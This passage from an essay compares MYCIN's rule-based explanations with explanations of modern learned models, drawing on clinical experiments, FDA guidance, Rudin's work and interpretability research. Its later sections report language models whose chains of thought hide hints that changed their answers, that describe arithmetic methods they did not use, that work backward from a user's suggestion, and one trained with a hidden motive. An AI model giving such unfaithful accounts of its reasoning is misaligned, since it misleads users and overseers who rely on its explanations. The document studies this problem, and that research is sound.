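| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

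MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so it is safer to say it matched the specialists than surpassed them. Any two judges also disagreed on about four prescriptions in ten. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later scored the judges' own prescriptions by the same method, and half the judges did better than all ten original prescribers.

MYCIN also recommended few drugs. Like MYCIN, the physicians who had treated the patients missed no treatable organism, but they had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

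The judges saw only prescriptions, without explanations, so the experiment could not show whether explanations mattered. Yu and colleagues left open whether practicing physicians would accept the program.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the group's reasons. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, whatever the data showed about their prescribing. To consult MYCIN, a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many about laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine that paused between questions when it was busy. A consultation could take half an hour or an hour.

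There were other reasons within the project. Two of its infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers were more interested in fixing MYCIN's design in a new program. They stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

MYCIN's builders decided not to offer it to physicians because they expected physicians to reject it for these practical reasons. The builders had long argued that earlier statistical programs failed largely because they could not explain their advice. MYCIN could, but its builders did not think this would be enough. Explanation may still have been necessary, but their judgment suggests that convenience was necessary too.

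### ONCOCIN in the clinic

The group designed its next medical program, ONCOCIN, around the clinic's routine. The program helped physicians treat cancer patients enrolled in experimental chemotherapy plans, and Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. Physicians already recorded test results and treatment on a paper form at each visit, and ONCOCIN put that form on a screen. While they entered the data, a second program worked out the treatment, so a recommendation was usually ready by the time they finished. Training took half an hour. A session took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced work the physician would have done by hand.

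ONCOCIN also gave explanations, showing a brief justification on one part of the screen for whichever drug dose the physician had selected. But the reported complaints were that the program interrupted physicians with extra questions and was not running when some patients came in. One of the most welcome additions was a printer that produced a note of the visit, so the physician didn't have to dictate one. Since ONCOCIN had explanations from the start, we can't infer from the complaints how physicians would have reacted to the program without explanations.

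Physicians also objected to having to justify any departure from ONCOCIN's recommended dose, even a slight change to suit a different pill size. The team's oncologists then set a range for each drug within which the program would accept changes without a justification.

Curt Langlotz, another member of the group, took this further by adapting ONCOCIN to critique the physician's own plan. The program compared that plan with the one it would have recommended and explained where and why they differed. The physician made the first decision and needed the program's reasons only where the two disagreed. Without those reasons, the physician could not have assessed the program's objections.

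The group admitted that they had relied on intuition and could not prove that explanations made a difference without controlled studies in a clinic. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a suitable method, comparing two versions of a program that differ in one feature. The group had used this method to test MYCIN's certainty factors, and found that the program's meningitis decisions changed very little over a wide range of values. They report no such test of explanations.

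### Experiments with explanations

*Anticipating the Second Decade*, by Shortliffe and Clancey, sets out seven steps for showing that a medical program is effective. The steps distinguish between whether physicians return to a program when its use is optional, whether they follow its advice, and whether patients benefit. An explanation could encourage physicians to use the program and follow its advice, but harm patients if it persuaded a physician to follow bad advice.

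Ye and Johnson tested persuasion directly in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, published in 1995. Twenty practicing auditors assessed the conclusions of a simulated expert system and saw three kinds of explanation: a trace of its rules, a justification of why its reasoning was sound, and an account of its strategy. The auditors accepted the conclusions more readily when they saw explanations, and justification had the largest effect. This fits Clancey's complaint that a trace leaves out the reasons for a rule. But Ye and Johnson measured how far the auditors' beliefs moved toward the system's conclusions, not whether the auditors made better decisions.

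Some medical experiments have the same problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the program's advice was correct. Anyone who agreed with the program more often would therefore have become more accurate, even if the explanation had only made them more trusting. An experiment has to include some incorrect advice to test whether explanations improve people's judgment or just persuade them to agree.

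Other researchers have measured what explanations add to predictions from models learned from data. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies on medical images, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They read each scan first without help, then with the model's prediction, and then with a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction alone. It reached 88.5% with the map, but that gain was not statistically significant. The map always came last, so even this small gain might have come from looking at the scan again.

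The same review describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that mark influential parts of the image. However, the participants were not medical experts, and their satisfaction is weak evidence of whether a physician would diagnose more accurately.

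Jabbour and colleagues included bad advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when its advice included an explanation highlighting parts of the X-ray.

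Some clinicians saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, so that an irrelevant feature such as the patient's age could produce a wrong diagnosis. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations gave clinicians a chance to notice that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but they did not prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

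Unexplained advice changed the decisions of both the neurosurgeons and the hospital clinicians. The hospital clinicians followed it often enough for a bad model to make their decisions clearly worse. These were experiments, with no patients at risk and no one liable for a mistake, so they can't establish what physicians would do in ordinary practice. But they make it hard to maintain the Stanford prediction that physicians will generally refuse advice that comes without reasons.

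### Validation or reasons?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that medicine should rely on thorough validation rather than explanations. They believed that the available methods for explaining learned models cannot reassure a physician that a particular decision is right, partly because the explanations may not describe the models well. They thought that testing a model on varied groups of patients would give better grounds for trust.

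A defender of explanation can reply that validation shows how often a program is right across many patients, but a physician is responsible for a single patient, who may be an exception. As the tetracycline rule shows, a physician needs to know the reason for a rule to recognize exceptions to it. This argument is strongest when the explanation gives a medical reason that the physician can check. It is much weaker for explanations that highlight parts of an X-ray, which did little to protect clinicians from biased models.

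US law has adopted part of the argument from responsibility. A 2016 act exempts software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One condition, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA can still allow software that fails this condition, but regulates it as a device.

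FDA's current guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and is not binding. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, report that for an independent review, the agency recommends that the software or its labeling describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, which data they relied on, and what clinical tests found. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown. FDA treats validation results as part of what a physician should review, alongside the details of the case. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year.

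One of the FDA's examples is close to MYCIN's task. In it, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements.

FDA treats urgent decisions differently because, it reasons, people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information. Several of FDA's examples fail the independent review condition for this reason. A modern MYCIN for acute meningitis might fail it too, however well it explained its reasoning, because treatment often can't wait.

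## How do explanations of learned models compare with MYCIN's?

MYCIN could answer HOW questions faithfully because it ran the same rules that it translated into English. A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, has no written rules. It passes an input, such as an X-ray or a question, through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and passes on a result. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company doesn't understand how its Claude models do most of what they do.

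A complete trace of a neural network, listing every multiplication, is easy to record and perfectly faithful, but nobody could learn much from its billions of numbers. Researchers have therefore tried to explain networks without looking inside them, to rely on what language models write about their own reasoning, and to trace only the most important parts of the internal computation.

### Explanations from the outside

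A post hoc explanation is produced after the output, by a different process from the one that produced the output. One common method fits a simpler model to the original. Researchers run the original model on many cases, record its outputs, and look for a short formula that gives nearly the same results. A user who asked a HOW question would get the reasons in the formula.

The news organization ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS is not a neural network, but its workings are a trade secret, so outsiders face a similar problem. ProPublica's formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objected that this conclusion did not follow. Age and criminal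 history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can reproduce the outputs of a tool that doesn't.

Another method marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, as in the X-ray experiments with clinicians. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the marked areas look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The marks don't show how the network used those parts of the image. MYCIN's answers to HOW would have had the same gap if they had listed laboratory results without the rule that used them.

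Rudin argues that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful to the original model, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10% of the time, and a user can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

She wants people to use models they can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS, for example, searches data for the list of IF-THEN rules that minimizes

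share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is .01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. From records in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
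3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and is about as accurate as the CORELS list on the same data. If a judge asked how the CORELS list had reached its prediction for a 30-year-old with five prior offenses, the answer would be rule 3. That answer would be faithful for the same reason that MYCIN's answers were.

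But Rudin's argument about complete faithfulness goes too far. MYCIN's answers left out almost all of the program and still described a particular conclusion correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires an explanation to identify the causally important factors and relate them correctly, but not to include every computation. It cites the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argued that an idealized account may be enough to understand a model meaningfully. On this view, the problem with the COMPAS formula is that it may have named the wrong factors, not that it was shorter than COMPAS.

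Another question is whether a readable model can perform well enough. Rudin's evidence that it can is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and prior offenses. She accepts that short rules about pixels would make no sense. For images, she describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads and feathers from its training images. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

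*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes up the same project for text. It sets two conditions for scores that show how much each part of an input mattered. The scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs with that kind of alteration. Without that training, hiding a word to see whether it mattered would test the model on text unlike anything it was trained on.

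Rudin's advice is hard to fault when a short list of rules is as accurate as a secret formula. For language models, the dispute is unresolved, and in 2026 Anthropic was still building tools to interpret its models after training.

### A language model's own account

A language model can answer a HOW question in fluent English. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which often improves the answer. The model uses this text to produce its answer, so the text isn't simply a post hoc explanation, but it may still leave out what determined the answer.

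Many researchers rely on a model's chain of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model being studied worked.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

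Young ran a larger version of the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. Models switched in 10,276 runs with written hints, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

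| What the hint told the model | Influenced runs | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

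The overall rate was 69.7%. Rates ranged across models from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor. The low rate for the professor's opinion matters for medicine because a physician who mentions a suspected diagnosis gives the model a similar hint. MYCIN's explanation for *E. coli* disclosed such a hint, the physician's earlier suggestion.

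The higher rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. A second automatic scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and Young did not check either method against human judgments.

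People who read only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can be incomplete without being false, as MYCIN's explanations were. But in these experiments the hint changed the answer, so a user would need to know about it.

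Sometimes the written steps are also wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. MYCIN could not have printed one rule and applied another.

How far a chain of thought can be trusted also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the text to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that the text's influence on the answer depends on how difficult the task is.

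### Tracing the computation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to find the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, actually takes. A single unit in a network usually has many unrelated roles, so a list of active units explains little. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the network using 30 million "features". A feature often corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

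For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features affected one another and the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses the same approach, gives the strength of each link as

strength of link = activity of the source feature × its weight on the target

Lindsey and colleagues removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. They then suppressed some of the features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

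When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When a user asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation came after the answer and described the method taught in schools, not the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic by a different process.

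One of the medical examples is close to MYCIN's subject. The prompt describes a 24-year-old woman with a severe headache, confusion, fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and the model has to name the one other symptom to ask about. It suggested a rash. In the graph, features for a stiff neck activated features for meningitis, which made "rash" more likely. A WHY answer from MYCIN would have had the same form, linking the question to the hypothesis it was meant to test.

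In another case, a pregnant woman had high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen. The model suggested asking about vision problems, a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the bile disorders whose features were also active in the graph. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped produce the first answer.

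MYCIN's history tree recorded what the program had done, whereas these graphs describe a replacement model that only approximates the network. Each graph is therefore a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a fraction of the computation. In 2025, understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

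Later tools have reduced the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a graph automatically and describes each group in English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that skips the graph. One copy of Claude turns a snapshot of the network's internal activity into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

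The method helped investigators find a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The investigators succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it. But the texts sometimes include made-up details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them in other ways.

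*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools of this kind help predict a model's behavior. In one case, Google's Gemma model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. The names of two values in the code, "max" and "min", caused the error. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

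The researchers gave another AI model descriptions of many such edits and asked whether each would change the behavior. Its predictions did not improve when it had access to Anthropic's new method or to either of two other tools that read internal activity. The text from Anthropic's method usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. A MYCIN rule states this kind of link, between a premise and a conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues did not test Lindsey's graphs or let the predictor run its own experiments.

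### Was MYCIN readable only because it was small?

MYCIN had about 500 rules, while the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) says that MYCIN's explanations were understandable, but that building a system from hand-written knowledge limits its size. MYCIN's narrow field also helped, because it kept the vocabulary small. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) says that early expert systems did far better on focused problems than on broad ones.

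It is therefore fairer to compare MYCIN with a model built for one narrow task, such as the CORELS list, than with a language model that answers questions on any subject. But MYCIN's small size was not enough to make it readable, since its original code for choosing drugs was too confusing to explain easily.

### Would a faithful trace give the reasons?

Clancey objected that MYCIN's trace showed which steps the program took but not why they were right. The same objection would apply even to a complete and faithful trace of a neural network. The graph for 36 + 59, for example, doesn't show why it is safe to combine a rough estimate with a last digit. Readers have to work out for themselves that numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with that last digit must be correct.

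In the same way, the meningitis graph links a rash to meningitis without giving the medical reason. The CORELS list is completely readable, but it doesn't explain why an 18-year-old man with no prior offenses should be treated as likely to be arrested. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish faithful reasoning from sound reasoning, since a faithful account of a model that reasons badly will describe bad reasoning.

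The graphs also leave out something like Clancey's strategic knowledge. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the user asked the model to multiply 5 by a cosine it could not compute, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The graph shows that the model worked backward from the suggestion, but not why it used the suggestion, because the method does not trace how the network selects which earlier words to use.

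The missing reasons are harder to recover for a neural network than for MYCIN. Clancey's group could at least ask the physicians who wrote the rules. Nobody wrote the links in a neural network. Training kept them because they helped the network fit its examples, and there may be no medical reason behind them.

Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the equipment and not to the patient's condition. A faithful trace could reveal such a fault, because a physician would see at once that relying on the word made no medical sense. MYCIN's developers had used its traces to find faults in this way.

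### MYCIN in later research on explanation

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) calls MYCIN's explanations foundational and reports that Swartout and Johanna Moore adopted NEOMYCIN's separation of different kinds of knowledge in a later system. Clancey brought the lessons into current debates with *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in which he and the psychologist Robert Hoffman argued that research on tutoring programs had already uncovered many of the challenges of explaining AI. Hoffman et al. (2023) cite that work and report that many machine-generated explanations are superficial and offer only hints about how a system works.

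Clancey also co-wrote *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for explainable AI researchers. It repeats his criticism of rule traces.

The similarities between MYCIN and newer work are not evidence of influence. Rudin mentions the expert systems of the 1970s as early logical models built by hand, but she bases her case on modern algorithms that find rules in data. Lindsey and colleagues produce graphs that, like MYCIN's history tree, show how intermediate steps led to an output, but they compare these graphs to the wiring diagrams of neuroscience and their tools to microscopes.

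MYCIN composed its English answers after the reasoning they described, but it took them from the rules it had run and the record it had kept. Rudin's objection to a second model that merely imitates the first therefore doesn't apply. Later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, calls MYCIN probably the first method for explainability and classes it as post hoc.

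*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* also says that users did not adopt early expert systems because they did not understand the systems' reasoning. It cites Teach and Shortliffe, among others, but their survey covered only what physicians wanted from such programs, so it can't support this claim.
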